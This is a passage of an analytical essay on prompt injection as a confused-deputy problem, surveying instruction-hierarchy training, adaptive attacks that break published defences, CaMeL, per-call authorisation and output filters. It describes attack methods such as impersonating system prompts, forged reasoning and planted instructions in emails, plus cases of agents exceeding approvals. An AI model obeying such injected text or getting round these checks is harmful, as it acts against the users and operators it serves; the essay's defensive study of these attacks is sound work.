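Developers try to repair this kind of confused deputy in two ways. They can train the model to rank the sources of its text so that it refuses the wrong requests itself, or they can leave the model unchanged and have ordinary software decide whether to allow each action. Training can improve the model's answers as well as its actions, while software checks control only its actions. However, persistent attackers still get past the training, and the software checks are harder to bypass.

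### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among message roles for when their instructions conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, gives the original order as system, user, tool. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

The paper writes the rule in terms of sets. B_0 contains every possible response, and C_i contains the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the highest. Then:

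B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one response is in both sets

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

Suppose the system message tells the model to keep a PIN secret. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model should give one, because it can follow both instructions. It should refuse a request for the PIN, because no response can satisfy both the user and the system message.

Read literally, the rule would also drop the French if the user asked for both at once. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reject only the part of a user prompt that conflicts with the system prompt and still help with the rest. For its training set, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to create such conflicts.

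To build training examples, Guo and colleagues first had a language model write task outlines, each with a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a lower-ranking message, and a short program to grade the response. The instructions were simple, such as to include the word "kiwi", so a failure pointed to a problem with ranking rather than ability. During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails filled in the blank. It tested a message on the model being trained, checked whether the response passed, and revised the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answered the final message several times, and the training reinforced whatever led to passing answers. The attacks got harder as the model improved.

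A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. The researchers therefore added harmless requests worded to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77% to 61%. The score for obeying the hierarchy rose slightly, so a test of security alone would have favoured the less useful model.

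After the full training, GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 94.1% on average across 16 tests of the hierarchy, up from 84.1%. Its resistance to OpenAI's own fixed set of injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. Its score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%, and its answers won 66% of comparisons with those of o1, an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

Ranking can also help against jailbreaks. If the operator writes a safety policy into the system prompt, a harmful user request conflicts with it, and the model has been trained to resolve such conflicts. With such a policy, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model still has to notice the conflict. These tests used conversations, so they do not show whether it would notice that a professional task, like those Wu and colleagues designed, requires content the policy forbids. No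 ranking of roles would have helped at Instagram, because owners and thieves both wrote as the user.

### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to choose the next attempt. More than 500 people also tried to break some of the defences in an online contest. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

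| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
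| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded at rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Most of the automated attacks on training-based defences impersonated system prompts, as one would expect from the theory of role confusion.

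The figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The attackers had large computing budgets, and those facing a detector could see its confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

Later tests support this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tried several defences on small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points.

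The strongest models resist prompt injection better but are still vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. As a defender, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget tested.

Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The lower observed rate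 suggests that some targets are much harder than others.

Guo and colleagues tested their trained model against 127 hired testers who could revise their attacks. For each combination of model and task type, the testers who broke it shared a bounty, usually $510. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, despite making more attempts per task against the trained version. When a second copy of the trained model checked the responses, the rate fell to 7.1%. An automated attacker became steadily more successful as it trained against the model. The training clearly lowers the risk, but an operator could not rely on it alone to protect a bank account.

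### Recognising attacks or recognising sources

Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist injections by remembering known attacks rather than by recognising their source. They argue that this causes a problem even when it works. If a model recognises an upload order as web text, it can ignore the order and still upload files for its user. But if it has only learned to treat uploads of secret files as suspicious, it has to treat the user's request the same way. As this suspicion increases, the model, rather than the user, increasingly decides what to upload.

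Guo and colleagues' results only partly answer this objection. The trained model usually did reveal a password when the higher-ranking message said that it was not confidential, so it was not simply reacting to the word. It also resisted fake system messages better than before when tested on attacks it had not seen in training. But it could have learned to recognise fake system messages as a type of attack, in which case it might still mistake a more convincing imitation for a real one. The role probes described earlier could help settle this. If the training works as intended, the model should internally represent a user's imitation of a system message as user text.

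Models are deliberately designed to overrule their users in some cases, such as when a user asks for help with a crime. Overruling is harder to justify when a user has lent the model credentials to work with the user's own files, because blocking a legitimate upload protects nobody.

### Two models, one of them without tools

Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues recount that developers solved it by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the visitor's text, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious commands. The database could then no longer read the visitor's text as a command. Ordinary language has no grammar that would allow this separation inside a prompt, and Narisetty and colleagues conclude that it has to happen outside the model.

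Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an early way to do so, and named the confused deputy as the most dangerous form of prompt injection. His design has three parts:

- A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the results under names such as $VAR1.

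To summarise an email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The quarantined model then writes a summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2, and the privileged model has the controller display $VAR2. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email can reach only the quarantined model, which has no means of carrying it out.

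Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the chat.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model has to ask the quarantined model for the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there. The attacker has changed a value the plan uses, but not its steps. The same thing happened in the attack with 42 that Rajani and colleagues described.

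### CaMeL on one email task

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, presents their solution, CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Bob's address is in the user's latest email.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
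2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label that records where it came from.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels the answer as derived from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy. The program may always fetch email, but it may send a message only to a trusted recipient. If the address is on the user's list of trusted addresses, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it.

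Suppose the email contains a hidden order to forward the user's whole mailbox. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards mail. Now suppose the hidden text makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The address has the right form, so it passes step 3. But its label shows that it came from an email, and it is not on the user's list, so the attack depends on whether the user approves the address.

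CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they are closer to the provenance tracking of Rajani and colleagues than to Hardy's capabilities, because they record where a value came from and who may read it.

### What CaMeL costs and cannot do

On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks such as banking and email, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who report these figures from the original paper, add that none of the injections CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. These drawbacks are modest for that level of protection, but Choi and colleagues found a much larger one. In their tests of forged facts, strict tracking of where data came from more than halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

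Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. When a policy doesn't settle a question, the user must decide, and people who see many approval requests tend to start approving everything. Willison doubts that users can manage such policies, and admits he finds AWS's permission system hard to understand.

Some useful tasks fit the design badly because untrusted text has to determine what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and adds any meeting request to a calendar, so the sender inevitably influences the calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the entry, but it cannot verify that the meeting is real. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by eleven researchers who openly accept this limit and gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary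 tasks.

CaMeL can also leak information through side channels, in which an attacker learns from how a program behaves instead of from what it sends. Its designers demonstrated two such attacks on it, one of which relies on an error the attacker triggers. Rajani and colleagues found a related gap in provenance tracking that follows only copied values.

Most tests of such designs have used fixed attacks, so it is uncertain how well the designs would withstand attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks every tool call against rules outside the model. Standard attacks on a small Qwen model succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from about 45% to 27%.

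This is weak evidence that Progent can resist a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company building agent-security tools, tried only one kind of adaptive attack. They suspect that disguising the malicious action made the agent less likely to attempt it, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent.

Adoption has been slow. According to an SC Media article written in or after April 2026 by a practitioner at the security company Sophos, no production-grade version of CaMeL exists, and none of the mainstream software for running agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, uses CaMeL or the two-model pattern.

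Google has borrowed part of the idea for Chrome's "User Alignment Critic", a separate Gemini model that it says was partly inspired by both designs. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a summary of the browsing agent's proposed action, and can veto it if it does not fit the user's goal. The critic is harder to attack because it is not shown web pages. But it is still a language model making a judgement, whereas CaMeL's interpreter applies a fixed rule.

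### Checking the user's rights at each call

CaMeL checks where a value came from. Per-request authorisation is simpler and checks whether the user is allowed to do what the agent is about to do. The tool looks up the user's permissions instead of the agent's, which are usually much broader.

In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance built on this principle. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes its central rule: "The model is never the control." An agent should not be able to open a record that the employee it works for cannot open in the company's ordinary software. The company should apply the employee's permissions when it searches for data, before anything reaches the model. Instructing the model in the system prompt to show people only what they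 may see is not enough, because someone can persuade the model to ignore the instruction.

The guidance also recommends that software refuse every tool call unless a rule permits it, and that a person approve any action with serious consequences, however confident the system is. Such rules work even if an injection has taken over the model. They would also have caught user A's request to see user B's calendar in Siu and colleagues' example.

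However, checking the user's rights does not stop every confused deputy. Suppose a web page tells an agent to email the user's tax return to a stranger. The user is allowed to open the file and to send email, so both calls pass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore recommends keeping two records: one of who delegated authority to whom, and one of where information came from. At each tool call, the system should check both that the user has the authority and that the text prompting the call came from a source entitled to use it. In the tax return example, the second check would fail because the instruction came from a web page.

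*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies per-request checks to agents that pass work to other agents. Every sensitive action must pass a reference monitor, a check outside the model that the model cannot skip. When a user starts a task, trusted software issues a capability that specifies a purpose, the types of data involved, the permitted operations and the permitted destinations. An agent can pass on a narrower capability but never a broader one, and cancelling the task cancels every capability derived from it.

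In the main example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and asks a second agent to format the summary. The second agent's capability allows it to return text only to the user. If a clause hidden in the contract tells the second agent to send the terms to an outside address, the monitor blocks the action. In tests with injected text, one open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and another in 44, and the monitor blocked them all. In longer exchanges, the monitor reduced the leak rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

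Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that such a monitor cannot prevent leaks through a destination that is both permitted and visible to an attacker if it ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends there. For example, an agent allowed to post comments on a public website could include a secret in one of them, and preventing that requires checking what the comment says.

### Answers that need no tool

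A monitor that checks tool calls can't catch a model answering a harmful question, or writing a misleading summary because of an injected document, since the model makes no tool call in either case. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such harms from its scope.

Wu and colleagues' work assignments show that adding tools does not close this gap. Their agents wrote harmful text into data files using tool calls that the user was entitled to request. The limit that Tran-Truong and colleagues prove for leaks has a close parallel here, because the text goes to someone who is allowed to receive the agent's output. But a contract can be labeled confidential before the agent reads it, whereas harmful text that a model composes has no label until something examines it.

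The nearest counterpart to a reference monitor is a filter that checks the output without the reasons given for it. Such a filter does not receive the story about a classifier that needs test data, so the story cannot affect its decision. Anthropic's cyber incidents offer some indirect support, because the monitor that reviewed Mythos 5's records flagged far more of the model's actions when it had no access to the model's reasoning. However, that monitor assessed actions after they happened, whereas the filter would check answers before delivery.

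Filters work best when their targets can be specified exactly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence setups, in which the attacker tried to extract secrets hidden in a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each response before delivery, and it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. An application can list its own secrets for such a check, but no list could contain every way of writing a threat or a recipe for a poison.

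A filter for harmful content therefore usually has to be a trained classifier, which can make mistakes and which attackers can probe. Nasr and colleagues warn that classifiers that judge outputs are vulnerable to the same kinds of manipulation as the models they check. A classifier still makes the attacker's task harder, because the output has to get past it and remain useful. For instance, an attacker who gets a model to encode its output may fool a filter that checks only plain text, but then has to decode the result.

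Such filters also block legitimate work. The sample insults that a moderation team needs may be identical to the ones a stranger wants, so a filter that ignores the reason for a request has to allow both or block both. A better classifier would not help, because the text is the same in both cases. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters had the same problem with properly contained tests.

Filters also block legitimate answers by mistake. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful answers but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. In 100,000 answers, it would block 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. These rates are invented, but any filter for something rare has the same problem. A looser cut-off would block less legitimate work but let more harmful answers through.

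An operator could reduce the conflict by setting the cut-off for each account. A moderation company that had proved its identity could have a looser filter for insults, while everyone else kept the strict one. Because the setting would be tied to the account, not the prompt, a stranger who copied the company's job description would gain nothing. The operator would have to check who its customers were, and a dishonest employee of the moderation company could still misuse the company's access. Some content, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, would stay blocked for every account.

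## How far the comparison with Hardy's compiler holds

When someone uses a language model to reach another party's files, money or accounts, the model fails much as Hardy's compiler did. The comparison is weaker when a model writes text it should have withheld. It hardly holds when a model breaks into systems that nobody gave it access to.

### The definition applied to each case

Gallo's definition requires that the requester lack a privilege, that the deputy have it, and that the deputy use it because of the request. It depends only on these conditions, so it can apply to a neural network as well as to a compiler.

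| Case | Who asked | What the asker lacked | What the deputy held | What misled it | What check would have stopped it | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler | A customer | Permission to write to the billing file | A licence to write to any file in the directory | A file name that carried no sign of whose permission applied | Whether the customer could write to the file | Yes |
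| Instagram's support assistant | A stranger | Any right to the account | The power to send password reset links | An email address that no working check compared with the one on file | Whether the address belonged to the account | Yes |
| Forged facts in a coding project | A stranger who posted a comment | Access to the developer's computer | A command line on that computer | Text that looked like the maintainer's comment | Whether the site's records named the maintainer as the author | Yes |
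| Forged reasoning in a web page | The page's author | Access to the user's secrets | Access to the file of secrets and to the internet | Text that read like the model's own reasoning | Whether the order to upload came from the user | Yes |
| Forged reasoning in a chat | The user | The developer's permission to get harmful answers | The ability to write them | Text that read like the model's own reasoning | A filter on the answer | Only if an ability counts as a privilege |
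| Work assignments | Whoever wrote the job | The developer's permission to get the content | The ability to write it | A task that could not succeed without the content | A filter on the output, with settings for each verified customer | Only if an ability counts as a privilege |
| Spies who claimed to be testers | The operators | Consent from the targets, and Anthropic's permission | The skill to break into systems | A false story about their employer | Proof that the targets had agreed to a test | Only if an ability counts as a privilege |
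| Cloud theft worded as administration | A user with working credentials | The owner's consent | Skill, plus the credentials that the user supplied | Routine technical wording | Whether the owner had agreed | Poorly |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | Permission to attack the real companies | Skill, but no permission either | The belief that real systems were part of the exercise | A list of permitted targets | Poorly |

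Forged reasoning appears twice because it made the agent misuse lent credentials but made the chat models release withheld content.

### Several authorities in one stream of text

Hardy traced the compiler's fault to its having two sources of authority and no way to specify which one it was using. Agents have the same problem with more sources. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading, and the finance agent pays with valid credentials. The payment service can identify the calling agent but cannot detect that the request began in a stranger's email. Tymshare's operating system had the same limitation when it checked the compiler's licence.

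Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the same fault between agents within one company in their report for Australia's industry department, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They note that the fault is not specific to AI, but consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question a user's authority. Training on the instruction hierarchy only partly changes this, since it does not establish what a particular user is entitled to.

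Once Hardy's compiler could switch between its authorities, the programmers could specify the right one for each job, but a model has to infer who is speaking. Ye and colleagues write that untrusted text that imitates a role "inherits that role's authority". If developers made a model declare whose authority it was using with each tool call, an attacker who had misled the model about the speaker would have corrupted the declaration too. Mellafe Zuvic calls a design circular if the model sets the limits on its own calls, and argues that no part of those limits should come from a model's output, even indirectly.

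### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

David C, the National Cyber Security Centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote his December 2025 post because he had met many security professionals who thought prompt injection was related to SQL injection. The two look alike because in both, an attacker supplies data that the system treats as an instruction.

A database carries out instructions but only stores data or uses them as values, so setting each command before adding the data prevents SQL injection. A language model doesn't have this division, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to prioritize instructions, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

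This is why David C calls the model inherently confusable, unlike a classic deputy. He argues that engineers can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no more access to sensitive tools than a stranger has.

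The post is inconsistent about how permanent the problem is. At one point David C argues that the risk cannot be mitigated, but elsewhere he says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated. The weaker claim is better supported, because his argument is about how current models work.

The contrast with classic deputies is also less sharp than it sounds. Hardy's solution did not make the compiler better at judging file names, and operators can limit a model's tool calls without making the model less confused, as CaMeL does. The pessimistic conclusion therefore applies most strongly to what a model writes, because its answers to users don't pass through a tool.

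### Probability and judgement

Surapani and colleagues list three ways agents differ from the operating systems for which engineers first described the problem. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority is spread over a chain of people, companies and programs. Hostile requests reach it inside documents, emails or tool results instead of as explicit calls.

Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time a customer named it, but a model attempts a forbidden action in only some runs, which makes the fault harder to find. The language can also matter. Mellafe Zuvic reports that, in tests of Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, linking an unauthorised action to the user's task raised the rate of attempts from 32% to 52% in English but lowered it from 24% to 4% in Spanish. The rise in English could be chance, and trouble with the output format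 may explain part of the difference.

This objection affects what passing a test proves, but not whether a given incident involved a confused deputy, because the definition concerns one request and one action. An engineer can find the compiler's fault by reading its code and confirm the repair by trying the billing file's name again. But a model that complies with an attack 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, would pass 20 tests in a row about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

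A further objection is that the compiler could not judge a request at all, whereas a model sometimes can, so a model that misses an attack it could have recognised is more like a careless clerk. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested agents with planted text that told them to leak a secret. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, resisted all ten common kinds of injection. When the text presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement, the most effective wordings succeeded every time. Yet a detector used only to decide whether a text was an injection flagged every reworded version, with no false alarms.

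The detector was unreliable, however. A policy that forbade disclosing the secret in any form cut the success rate of the reworded attacks from 31.9% to zero. When the policy named particular behaviours but left out the general ban, the rate was 48.8%. Ye and colleagues caution that these rates depend on the wordings they used, and a fixed set of wordings cannot show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapts. They also cite research suggesting that models detect injections by shallow cues, such as matching words.

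A model also needs evidence to exercise judgement. When an owner and a thief would word a request identically, as in the Instagram case, even a very capable model is in the same position as the compiler unless it has other evidence of who is asking.

### Long chains and hidden requests

The other two differences require additions to Hardy's account but do not undermine it. Authority already passed through several parties in the AWS examples, where a contractor acted for many customers. Agents lengthen this chain of authority, and companies often lose track of it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments.

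Longer chains also weaken Hardy's remedy. Gallo accepts that a capability prevents the classic fault when a customer hands it over for a particular job, but only for that one step. If the deputy keeps the capability and later uses it for someone else's request, the permission and the request no longer match. Each step therefore needs both permission to act and evidence of which request it continues.

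Authority passed along such a chain can also have effects its giver did not intend when no deputy is confused. In the working draft *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested whether Claude Code does only what its user has approved. In one scenario, a developer approves an exact command that records changes in a project's history. A script already in the project adds every changed file before each recording, so the command can also record an edit the developer did not mean to include, which happened in nine of 20 runs. Wang planted the script, so the rate does not show how often this happens in ordinary projects.

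There was no attacker, and the model ran the approved command without changing it. The developer could have recorded the extra edit himself, so he had the privilege and the case falls outside Gallo's definition. It resembles the Tymshare case in one respect, because the approval specified a command but not the files it could affect. Wang also built a token that ties each approval to a user, session and command. The token made no significant difference here, because all three were correct.

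The customer of Hardy's compiler chose the file himself, but an agent can act on requests hidden from its user. Cross-site request forgery exploits browsers in much the same way. An agent needs a record of where each request came from, like a browser's Origin header, and software must keep that record rather than the model.

### Whose authority a jailbreak borrows

A confused deputy uses one party's authority on behalf of another. When a user talks a chat model into writing something harmful, that user may be the only person in the conversation, so there seems to be no other party.

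One reply is that the operator and the developer are principals too, even when absent. Reid and colleagues define a principal as the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts and to whom its actions are ultimately attributed, and the operator clearly fits this definition. Surapani and colleagues treat the operator as a separate principal whose policy may prohibit what a user requests. In their analysis, a user's own injection violates security when the user exercises authority reserved for the operator or for other people, for example by using a staff-only tool.

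This reply succeeds for tools, since a customer who persuades a shop's assistant to issue an undeserved refund has used the shop's authority over its money. Whether it succeeds for text depends on what counts as a privilege. Gallo defines a privilege as an operation on a resource, so the privilege for a harmful text h would have to be something like (produce, h). Saying that the model holds this privilege could mean that it is permitted to produce h or that it is able to.

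If a privilege is a permission, the sample insults from the moderation example fit the definition. The developer may allow a moderation team to have them, so a stranger who copies the team's job description is using a permission meant for the team. A working recipe for a nerve agent does not fit, because the developer allows nobody to have one, so there is no permission for the user to borrow.

If "privilege" means an ability, the results are reversed. The recipe fits the comparison because a model that knows it has something the user lacks, but the insults don't fit because the stranger could write them himself. Neither meaning of "privilege" covers both kinds of content, although a model may produce both for the same reason.

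Open models raise a further difficulty for the reply. Someone who runs gpt-oss-20b on his own computer is both its user and its operator, and OpenAI plays no further part in what the model does. Forged reasoning can still get past the model's refusals and produce something that OpenAI's rules may forbid, but it doesn't give the user access to anything OpenAI controls. It is more accurate to say that the model failed to follow its developer's rule than that it lent the user its developer's authority.

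Forged reasoning fits the comparison better than other jailbreaks do, because the user exploits the trust that a model places in its own conclusions. But that trust attaches to a message role, and a role is not a party with rights of its own. The comparison explains how the forgery influences the model without identifying anyone whose authority the user has taken.

### Who has to fix the fault

Surapani and colleagues explain how the remedy for prompt injection depends on how the problem is described. If it is a failure to understand language, the remedy is a better classifier, which attackers will keep trying to beat. If it is a confused-deputy problem, the remedy is a structural change that prevents text from an untrusted source from causing a sensitive action without an independent check.

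The model developer is mainly responsible for improving the model's understanding, because it controls the training. The operator is mainly responsible for independent checks, because it lends the credentials and knows which customer owns which account. Reid and colleagues likewise assign these controls to the deploying organisation, as long as it runs all the agents. When agents from several organisations work together, no single organisation can check the whole chain, so the organisations need shared rules and ways of identifying agents.

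The companies that make agent frameworks could also do much of this work. They are in a similar position to Tymshare's operating-system designers, since a change to the framework can protect every application built on it. Mellafe Zuvic found that three widely available products currently leave it to the application's developer to check each call. David C recalls that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

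An operator can add such a check without first deciding which description is right. Mellafe Zuvic points out that the check works the same way whether a forbidden call results from an injection or from a hidden trigger planted in the model during training, because the software compares the call with the same rules in both cases.

Checks on tool calls do little to stop a model from producing text it should withhold, so that responsibility falls on the developer and on any host that can filter the model's output. When someone runs an open model privately, no host can add a filter, and the only protection is the refusal training the developer completed before release.
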